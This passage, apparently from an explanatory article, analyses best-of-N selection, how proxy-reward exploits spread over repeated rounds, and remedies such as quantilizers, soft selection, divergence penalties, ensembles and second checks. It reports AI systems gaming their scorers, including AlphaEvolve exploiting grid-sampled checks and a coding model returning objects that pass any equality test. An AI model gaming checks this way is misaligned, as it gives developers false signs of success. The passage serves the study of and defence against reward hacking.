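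The repeated and single-round versions also reached essentially the same reward for a given KL divergence, as the equivalence with $N^T$ candidates predicts. This supports the idealisation as a model of the proxy score. The comparison used the reward being optimised, so it does not show whether the answers kept getting better.

Training rarely copies the winners exactly. Suppose each round moves the generator only halfway from its old distribution to the winners'. A rare exploit then becomes about 4.5 times as common each round instead of eight times. In the example, the exploit share goes from 0.1% to 0.4%, 2.0%, 8%, 29% and 62%, so exploits become the majority in round 5 instead of round 4. Developers may choose partial copying. *Faster WIND* (2024) notes that Sessa and colleagues' anchor can follow the model as a moving average, so that it changes gradually. In an experiment in *Extreme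 Region Policy Distillation* (2026), the student model did not fully match its teacher after a cautious ten training steps per round.

A finite training set can also lose an exploit altogether. If exploits start at one in a million candidates, they make up about 8 in a million winners after the first round of selecting the best of eight. A set of 100,000 winners then has a 45% chance of containing none, which leaves the model no example to copy. But a model may also learn a general trick from a handful of winners and use it more often than it appeared in the training set.

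New prompts in each round break the equivalence in a different way. If an exploit depends on the prompt, such as a wrong answer to one question that the reward model overrates, training on it does not make a comparable exploit more likely on the next question. Each prompt then goes through only one round of selection, and exploits stay at 0.8% of winners. An exploit that works on any prompt, such as a confident tone that the reward model overrates, becomes more common over successive rounds. Training can even make it appear on prompts where the original generator never produced it.

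### Program search that builds on its top scorers

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, repeats selection without changing a model's weights. It keeps a population of programs and shows some of the better-scoring ones to a language model, which writes modified versions. The user's scoring code evaluates these, and those that score higher become the starting point for later versions.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied repeated selection to 67 mathematical problems. They matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. They also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding real solutions. Some loopholes arose because the scoring code checked a condition only at selected points. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere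 but the code samples it on a grid, a candidate can dip below zero between the grid points and still pass. Other loopholes arose because the scoring relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

Selection acts on far more candidates than there are programs. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, each program is a search that runs for a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, and reports the best construction it finds. One program may test millions of constructions, so a fault that affects one in a million can turn up in a single run. That program is then given to the language model as an example of success.

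This process also differs from the idealised rounds because modifying a winner may produce a candidate that the generator would hardly ever write from scratch. The calculation with $N^T$ candidates does not account for such exploits, because their original rate is effectively zero.

In mathematics, unlike in most tasks, people can often check the final construction more strictly than the search did. Georgiev and colleagues scored some polynomials at a limited number of points during the search, then tested the results on finer grids. For a three-dimensional version of the moving-sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can pass through a corridor with corners, they estimated the volume of AlphaEvolve's best shape as 1.84 and proved that it was at least 1.81. Such checks keep people from mistaking an exploit for a discovery, although the search may still have wasted time on it.

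A surprising score can also be correct. On a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted the group's belief about which values were possible. The group was wrong because it had overlooked the consequences of a condition in the problem, and another mathematician later proved the inequalities that the results had suggested.

Milder losses are harder to recognise as exploits. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The resulting programs beat the starting program by a smaller margin in the final tests than during the search. The search scores were noisy enough that the researchers had to average over several random seeds, so at least part of the shortfall is probably the ordinary winner's curse.

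Repeated selection sometimes produces agents that are also more reliable on new tasks. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four methods that revise the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model over up to 20 generations. They ran each method on two kinds of agent and two sets of tasks, which produced 16 final agents. On tasks that the search had never used, ten of the 16 were more reliable than the agents they started from. That is close to the eight expected by chance, but the two methods that focus on engineering the agent produced improvements in seven of eight cases.

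All 16 final agents solved some tasks that the original agent had never solved and failed some that it had. Wang and colleagues also tested which existing agents were the best starting points for further changes, and the top scorer was not the best in any of four pools. The idealised calculation assumes that the winners' scores carry over in full to the next round. Here a high score did not reliably predict what the next round would produce, which should slow the progress of both good candidates and exploits.

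### When the scorer changes as well

If the proxy is repaired so that exploits score below every honest candidate, selection starts to remove them. An exploit then wins only if all eight draws are exploits, so a share $s$ of exploits becomes $s^8$ after one round. A repair after round 3 of the example reduces the share from 40% to less than 0.1% in one round. A repair after round 4 reduces it from 98% to 87%, then 34%, then 0.02% over three rounds. Repairing the proxy one round later adds two rounds to the recovery because, at 98%, most sets of eight contain no honest candidate to select.

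Repairing only some of the faults works much less well. Suppose the score has two unrelated faults, each with an exploit rate of 0.1%, and exploits of the first outscore exploits of the second. After three rounds, 40% of outputs exploit the first fault and 24% exploit the second. If the developer repairs only the first, exploits of the second have the top score and make up 89% of winners one round later.

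Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, observed a similar shift in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with test code that had three known faults. One fault let a program return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. Once about 40% of the model's programs were exploits, the researchers repaired two of the faults and continued training. After 60 more steps, between 49% and 61% of the programs exploited the remaining fault, depending on which fault it was.

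In another branch, Beigi and colleagues replaced the faulty tests with complete ones, and the exploit rate fell from 40% to 3%. When they brought back the faulty tests 80 steps later, exploits returned to 25% of programs within 22 steps, whereas reaching that level had taken 164 steps in the original training. They attribute the faster return to an ability to judge what the tests will accept, which the model still showed when they questioned it directly. Selection alone would also make the return faster, because exploits were still at 3%. If exploits had grown at the same rate in the original training, they would have started at about one in 30 million programs. These explanations are hard to separate with this experiment, and both may be right. Under either explanation, training on a correct score had not returned the model to its original state.

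Researchers can also plan to repair the scoring repeatedly. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to look for a measure of complexity that falls as a step-by-step procedure simplifies a geometric shape. Such a measure would show that the procedure must end. In early runs, some candidates relied on the number of certain by-products created so far, which indicates how many steps have passed, not the shape's complexity. Bérczi removed this information from the input and required identical inputs to give identical outputs. Over about eleven runs, he added harder cases whenever a candidate passed too easily, and found that some perfect scores came from weak test cases or faulty scoring.

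One candidate eventually met the criterion on all 71 test cases, but Bérczi then found a counterexample to a conjecture he had based on it. He added the counterexample and other difficult cases to bring the total to 100, and ran the search again. The new candidate passes all 100, but the result is still a conjecture because the search selected for success on exactly those cases. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that, without a smooth score, AlphaEvolve searches tend either to stall or to exploit the scorer. Bérczi spent more time on the test cases, inputs and scoring rules than on any other part of the project.

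## Drawing fewer candidates and selecting less sharply

Repairing a score requires somebody to find its fault first. Until then, a developer can limit the damage by drawing fewer candidates, by favouring the top scorer less strongly, or by making the score itself more cautious. (The worked figures below that name no source are fresh arithmetic. Unless they state otherwise, they use the model in which honest values are uniform between 0 and 1 and worthless exploits outscore every honest candidate.)

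### Stopping at the peak

Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm called HedgeTune for finding the peak N. A developer first collects a sample of candidates that have both a proxy score and a true utility. A language-model judge, or a reward model too expensive to run on every candidate, can stand in for true utility. HedgeTune replaces each proxy score by its rank in the sample and solves for the N at which expected true utility has zero slope:

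$$\int_0^1 m(q)\,(1+N\log q)\,q^{N-1}\,dq=0$$

Here m(q) is again the mean true utility at proxy rank q. For the earlier curve $m(q)=q^4-q^{25}$, each power $q^a$ contributes $a/(N+a)^2$ to the integral, so the equation becomes $4/(N+4)^2=25/(N+25)^2$. Its solution is N = 10, the same peak as before.

If the curve of expected utility against N has several turning points, the solution may be a local minimum, as in the cubic example. A developer can avoid this by using the same labels to estimate expected utility at every N and choosing the N with the highest estimate.

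Khalaf and colleagues had the small model Pythia-1.4B write 60,000 answers to a single summarisation prompt. They made the proxy equal to true reward except among the top scorers, where true reward fell as the proxy rose. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, tuned soft best-of-N (a gentler selection rule described below) earned about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N at the same N, from roughly N = 50 upwards. Plain best-of-N with fewer candidates might have achieved much of the same gain.

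A fault that affects 5% of answers is easy to find, since a sample of 100 has only a 0.6% chance of missing it. An exploit that occurs once in a thousand draws is harder to find, because the chance that n labelled candidates contain no example of it is $0.999^n$, which is still 37% for 1,000 candidates.

If the sample contains no exploit, true utility seems to rise up to the top rank. The equation then has no solution, and the developer has no reason to stop drawing candidates. Drawing 1,000 would give an expected utility of 0.367, compared with 0.939 at the true peak of 31. Finding the exploit but misjudging its rate reduces expected utility much less. A developer who believes exploits are four times as common as they are stops at about 15 candidates, and one who believes they are four times as rare stops at about 63. Expected utility is still 0.92 in both cases.

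Developers find more exploits by labeling candidates near the top of the ranking, as with checking winners by hand. If a developer scores 10,000 candidates and labels only the 100 highest-scoring ones, about ten of those 100 will be exploits.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose *best-of-Poisson*, which draws one candidate plus a Poisson-distributed number of others, with mean μ. Its winners have almost the same distribution as the theoretical optimum for a reward with a KL penalty, and μ is its only setting. But randomising the number of draws does not in itself protect against exploits. If each candidate is an exploit with probability p, an exploit wins with probability $1-(1-p)e^{-\mu p}$. For p = 0.01 and an average of 100 draws, this is 63%, the same as for exactly 100 draws.

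### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Best-of-N most strongly favours the top-ranked candidates, where the most damaging exploits are. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule called a *quantilizer*, which chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction s of candidates. The motivating example in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) is a system meant to make money on the stock market, whose goal ignores whether it causes a crash.

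A quantilizer makes no candidate more than 1/s times as likely, so it returns an exploit with probability at most p/s. In the model, the honest candidates in the top fraction fall short of 1 by about s/2 on average. The total loss is therefore about

$$\frac{p}{s}+\frac{s}{2}$$

which is smallest at $s=\sqrt{2p}$. For p = 0.001, the best s is 4.5% and expected utility is 0.956, compared with 0.939 for the best best-of-N. For p = 0.01, the best s is 14% and expected utility is 0.868, compared with 0.822.

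A quantilizer returns fewer exploits than best-of-N because it spreads its preference evenly over the top fraction s of candidates. Best-of-N makes top-ranked candidates up to N times as likely as in a single random draw, and its winners that don't exploit the score fall short of the top by about 1/N. A quantilizer with s = 2/N has the same shortfall but makes top-ranked candidates only N/2 times as likely, so it returns half as many exploits.

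In practice, a developer draws a batch of candidates, keeps the few with the highest scores and picks one of those at random. Keeping only one is best-of-N. Keeping more requires a larger batch to maintain quality:

| Candidates kept (p = 0.001) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best batch size, approximately | 31 | 54 | 120 | 235 | no limit |
| Expected true utility | 0.939 | 0.947 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.956 |

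Choosing between the top two of 54 candidates gives nearly half of the possible improvement, and getting most of the rest takes four times as many draws again.

If the proxy has no exploits, this caution lowers quality unnecessarily. A quantilizer choosing at random from the top 4.5% then averages 0.978, whereas best-of-235 averages 0.996. The loss is larger when candidates' values have no upper limit. With normally distributed values, the quantilizer's choice averages 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.8 for best-of-235. Drawing more candidates would raise the best-of-N figure but not the quantilizer's.

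A quantilizer also fails abruptly if s is smaller than the exploit rate. When exploits make up 5% of draws, every candidate in the top 4.5% is an exploit, while best-of-31 would still return an honest candidate 20% of the time. Repeated selection can cause this failure even if s exceeded the exploit rate at the start. Suppose a developer with p = 0.001 trains a generator on the candidates selected by a 4.5% quantilizer. Exploits make up 2.2% of the generator's output after one round and 50% after two, so the third round selects only exploits.

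Somebody who knows where the exploits rank can do better than a quantilizer. In this model, choosing at random among the candidates between the 98th and 99th percentiles of the score would never return an exploit and would be worth 0.986. But if exploits filled that band instead, the rule would always return one. The quantilizer's advantage is that its limit of p/s on the chance of returning an exploit holds wherever the exploits rank.

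### What a quantilizer guarantees

Suppose the proxy never underrates a candidate and overrates the generator's candidates by k on average. A quantilizer makes no candidate more than 1/s times as likely as it is under the generator, so the quantilizer's choice is overrated by at most k/s on average. In the example with p = 0.001, exploits are overrated by 1, so k is 0.001 and the limit for s = 4.5% is 0.022. Best-of-N has a similar limit of Nk.

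*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains Taylor's proof that some quantilizer has the best guarantee of any rule against errors of this kind. It then considers proxies that can underrate candidates as well as overrate them. If errors have no limit in either direction, a huge overestimate at the top can cancel a huge underestimate elsewhere, so the average error gives no information about the top. In that case, only copying the generator has any guarantee. If underestimates have no limit but no candidate is overrated by more than a fixed amount, the best guarantee comes from either taking the top scorer or copying the generator, and a quantilizer between them does worse.

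Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks in which the proxy differed from the real aim. A car had to climb out of a valley quickly, and the proxy was how far right it was. A one-legged robot had to hop forward, and the proxy was how far it leaned forward. The third task was a pinball game in which the proxy was the score, but the real aim also penalised trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it earned points indefinitely. The base distribution came from 380 to 3,835 recorded human attempts per task. Carey trained neural networks to imitate the attempts with the highest proxy scores, down to the top 1%, and compared them with reinforcement learning on the proxy and with imitation of all the attempts.

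The quantilizers beat reinforcement learning on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot, and only at the top 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Lack of data may be one reason, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines", but these results support that claim only for the comparison with reinforcement learning.

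*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses a cut-off on the score instead of a fixed fraction. Its agent first visits every state of the environment, then picks one at random among those whose observed reward is above the cut-off, and stays there. The average loss is close to zero when corrupt states, which show a false reward, are a small share of all states. A developer has to set the cut-off so that many good states lie above it, or the agent will be choosing mostly among corrupt ones.

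### Soft best-of-N

*Soft best-of-N* gives every candidate in the batch some chance of winning. It picks each candidate with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where r is the candidate's score. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows the method approaches plain best-of-N.

The rule depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose a batch of 100 contains one exploit with a score of 10, while the other candidates score between 0 and 1. At β = 5 the exploit is practically certain to win. If the developer first replaces the scores with ranks scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the exploit's score is about 1 and its chance of winning falls to about 5%. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) assume scores converted in this way in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, and prove that the KL divergence from the generator is then at most β nats, however many candidates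 the developer draws.

For a large batch, the density of the winner's rank $q$ is $\beta e^{\beta q}/(e^\beta-1)$. Selection makes the top rank about β times as likely, and honest winners fall short of 1 by about 1/β, as in best-of-N with N = β. With p = 0.001, the best setting is β = 32, which gives an expected utility of 0.938, almost exactly the same as a hard choice among 31 candidates. Soft best-of-N is therefore useful against a rare exploit mainly when something else has already fixed a large N, because the softer choice can offset the excess candidates.

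HedgeTune can also choose β. It raises β until true reward and proxy rank are uncorrelated among the answers the rule returns. Khalaf and colleagues tried this with the small reward models they had trained. The tuned rule reached the peak of plain best-of-N and did not fall afterwards. For reward models that made every selected answer worse, the tuned β was 0, which means choosing an answer at random.

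Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-N on harmful questions. Olmo-2 1B generated the answers, and a language model judged how harmless the selected ones were. With ArmoRM, a strong reward model, sharper selection worked better. With Beaver, a weaker one, plain best-of-N gave worse answers at large N, and softer selection reduced the decline. However, the better reward model mattered far more than the selection rule. The plotted scores under Beaver all lie between about 0.48 and 0.52, whereas changing to ArmoRM raised harmlessness to about 0.8. Beaver was trained for helpfulness, so harmlessness was an especially hard test for it.

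Their theory explains why smoothing can help. It measures the proxy's error by

$$\frac1\beta\log \mathrm{E}\left[e^{\beta(\text{error})^2}\right]$$

which is the average squared error at β = 0 and approaches the largest squared error as β grows. If one candidate in a thousand has an error of 1 and the rest are exact, the measure is 0.001 at β = 0, 0.03 at β = 5 and 0.65 at β = 20. As selection becomes sharper, performance depends more on the proxy's worst mistakes.

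Aminian and colleagues use this measure to derive upper bounds on the loss, and find conditions under which the bound for soft best-of-N is smaller than the one for plain best-of-N. When the proxy has no error, the bound for plain best-of-N is smaller. A smaller upper bound does not prove that a rule does better. In the example with rare exploits, the bound for soft best-of-N exceeds 1 at every β, so it provides no guarantee, because utility lies between 0 and 1.

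### A penalty for moving away from the generator

KL divergence is a poor warning of rare exploits because it grows so slowly. The *chi-squared divergence* responds more strongly. It is calculated from the ratio of each candidate's probability as a winner to its probability as a single draw. The average of this ratio over the winners is the *coverage coefficient*, and subtracting 1 gives the chi-squared divergence. When best-of-100 raises an exploit from 0.1% of draws to 9.5% of winners, the exploit contributes about 0.4 nats to the KL divergence but about 9 to the coverage coefficient.

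Huang, Block and colleagues, whose lower bound for best-of-N appeared earlier, proposed selecting with a penalty on this divergence. The best distribution under the penalty has a simple form. Candidates below some score have no chance, and above it the probability of selection rises in a straight line with the score. Suppose that the top fraction w of candidates has a chance. The top rank then gains by a factor of 2/w, and honest winners fall short by w/3. The rules compare as follows when exploits rank at the very top:

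| Rule | Gain of the top rank | Shortfall of honest winners | Smallest total loss | Best expected utility at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N | 1/N | 2√p | 0.939 |
| Soft best-of-N on ranks, large batch | β | 1/β | 2√p | 0.938 |
| Chi-squared penalty, large batch | 2/w | w/3 | 1.63√p | 0.949 |
| Quantilizer, large batch | 1/s | s/2 | 1.41√p | 0.956 |

All four losses are proportional to √p, so making exploits a hundred times rarer cuts each loss to a tenth. Finding and removing faults therefore improves results more than changing the rule does. Best-of-N needs only 31 draws to reach its figure.

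Huang and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, their rule does not get worse as N grows. According to *From Curiosity to Caution*, the rule is too conservative in practice and, for most combinations of generator and reward model, struggles to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Its objection is that the penalty treats every departure from the generator alike, including moves towards better answers. The paper proposes a competing method, but it shares an author, Adam Block, with the paper by Huang and colleagues.

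Wachi and colleagues adapted the rule to systems with a safety filter. Their version removes the answers that fail the filter, clips the remaining rewards to a fixed range and then applies the chi-squared penalty among the survivors. Let ε be the safety model's typical error, b the filter's threshold, a the share of answers that pass, R the width of the clipped range and γ the weight of the penalty. The chance of returning an unsafe answer is then at most

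$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{b^2a}+\frac{\varepsilon}{b}\sqrt{\frac{R}{\gamma a}}$$

The first term is the earlier limit on contamination, and the second limits how much the ranking can add. Neither contains N. For the filter in the earlier example, the first term was 1.3%, and with γ = R the second is 11.6%. The rule therefore keeps the unsafe share below 13% for any number of draws, whereas under plain selection it could approach 100%. The limit is still loose, because it is ten times the contamination.

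In the simulation, the rule prevented most of the takeover by unsafe answers. In the language-model test with Beaver, its unsafe rate stayed closer to that of a random survivor than plain selection's did. With Skywork-Reward-V2, it did worse than plain selection. At N = 256, 8.7% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 6.8% under plain selection and 9.1% for single draws. Skywork ranked most safe answers above unsafe ones, so limiting its influence also limited this benefit. A developer who could tell in advance which reward model ranked safe answers higher would use that one and have less need for the penalty.

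### Lower scores for unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* adjusts individual scores instead of the selection rule. It assumes that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it usually sees. The method takes the reward model's internal representation of an answer, at some middle layer, and trains a second, smaller network to predict that representation. The training data are ordinary answers from the generator, so the method needs prompts but no labels. On a familiar kind of answer the prediction is accurate, and on an unusual one the error is larger. The final score is

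$$\text{reward}-\lambda\times\text{prediction error}$$

and the answer with the highest final score wins. Computing the penalty costs about as much as computing the reward.

The tests used the same generator and reward model as the earlier results for this paper, and the second network learned only from answers to the school problems in GSM8K:

| Correct answers | Reward alone, N = 512 | Reward and penalty, best N | Reward and penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
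|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on the school problems and about half of it on BigBench-Hard, but accuracy still peaked and then fell as N grew. The paper describes accuracy on GSM8K as rising with N throughout, but its table shows a fall of 1.5 points after the best N. The fall on BigBench-Hard is 7.5 points. The paper also claims a 15.5% relative gain on GSM8K, which compares the new method at its best N with plain best-of-N at 512 candidates. The gain is 13% when both methods use 512 candidates and 4% when each uses its best N.

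On the two harder tests, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward. The most typical answer was correct more often than the one the reward model scored highest, which is good evidence that the reward model was misleading there. It also means that the method succeeded partly by ignoring the reward, so a developer with a better reward model would gain less from it. On GSM8K, the best results came from giving the penalty 60% to 80% of the total weight. At 20%, accuracy at N = 512 was only 72.5%.

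Familiarity is itself only a proxy for correctness. In the laundry example, the penalty moved the wrong solution from first to 996th among 1,000 candidates. The paper attributes this to the solution not following the required answer format, which has little to do with its arithmetic error. A wrong answer in the usual format would get a small penalty, and a correct answer by an unusual method could get a large one. The test results do not show how often either happens.

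The second network has to copy the reward model's representation fairly well, but networks that copied it more accurately gave slightly worse selections, because they predicted unusual answers well too. When the target was a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model, the penalty hardly helped at moderate weights, and accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

### Several reward models

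Another way to make a score cautious is to train several reward models and judge each candidate by the worst rank any of them gives it. An exploit then succeeds only if it works on every model in this *ensemble*. Averaging the raw scores offers less protection, because one model's very high score can dominate the average.

The benefit of an ensemble depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose three reward models each have an exploit rate of 1%. If their faults are unrelated, only one candidate in a million exploits all three, and the peak N rises from about 10 to about 1,000. If one exploit in five works on all three, the ensemble's exploit rate is 0.2% and the peak N is 22. Adding more members with the same faults would not raise the peak further.

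Shared faults are likely when an ensemble's members start from the same language model or learn from the same comparisons. If the people who supplied the comparisons tended to prefer confident answers, every member can learn to overrate a confident tone. Iyengar's language-model judges had this problem with mathematics answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) state their conclusion in their title, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. Khalaf and colleagues likewise say that ensembles and other remedies have had varying success.

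### A second check on the winner

A developer can also test candidates with a method that works differently from the proxy, such as a human reviewer, a stricter set of tests or a proof checker. If the check rejects most exploits and no honest candidates, the effective exploit rate becomes p multiplied by the share of exploits that the check misses. The formula for the chance that an exploit wins stays the same, with this lower rate in place of p. For p = 0.001, with N counting the candidates that would pass the check:

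| Exploits that the check misses | Peak N | Expected utility at the peak | At N = 1,000 | At N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (no check) | 31 | 0.939 | 0.367 | less than 0.001 |
| Half | 44 | 0.956 | 0.606 | 0.007 |
| One in ten | 99 or 100 | 0.980 | 0.904 | 0.368 |
| One in a hundred | 316 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.905 |

A check that catches nine exploits in ten improves the result at every N above 1 and moves the collapse from 1,000 candidates to 10,000. Utility still peaks and then falls unless the check catches every exploit.

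The developer can avoid running a resource-intensive check on every candidate by checking the top scorer first, moving to the next one if it fails, and stopping at the first that passes. This selects the same candidate as checking the whole batch and picking the highest scorer that passes. With 100 candidates and p = 0.001, it takes about 1.1 checks per question on average.

The check's value depends on the share of exploits it misses among candidates with very high proxy scores, which can be much higher than its miss rate on ordinary wrong answers. If the reward model overrates answers with a confident tone, a reviewer who is equally swayed by that tone will miss many of the answers that won because of it. The model-written tests that He and colleagues studied had a similar weakness, because the misunderstandings behind the wrong programs also affected the tests. A developer should therefore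 estimate the miss rate on past winners, judging them by a more careful standard than the check itself.

The check's rejection rate can also help the developer detect exploitation of the proxy. Suppose the check catches nine exploits in ten and p = 0.001. It then rejects about 3% of top scorers at N = 31, 9% at N = 100 and 57% at N = 1,000. Mistaken rejections of honest candidates would not normally become much more common as N grows, so a steep rise suggests that exploits are reaching the top of the ranking. The developer can then examine the rejected winners to find the fault in the score.
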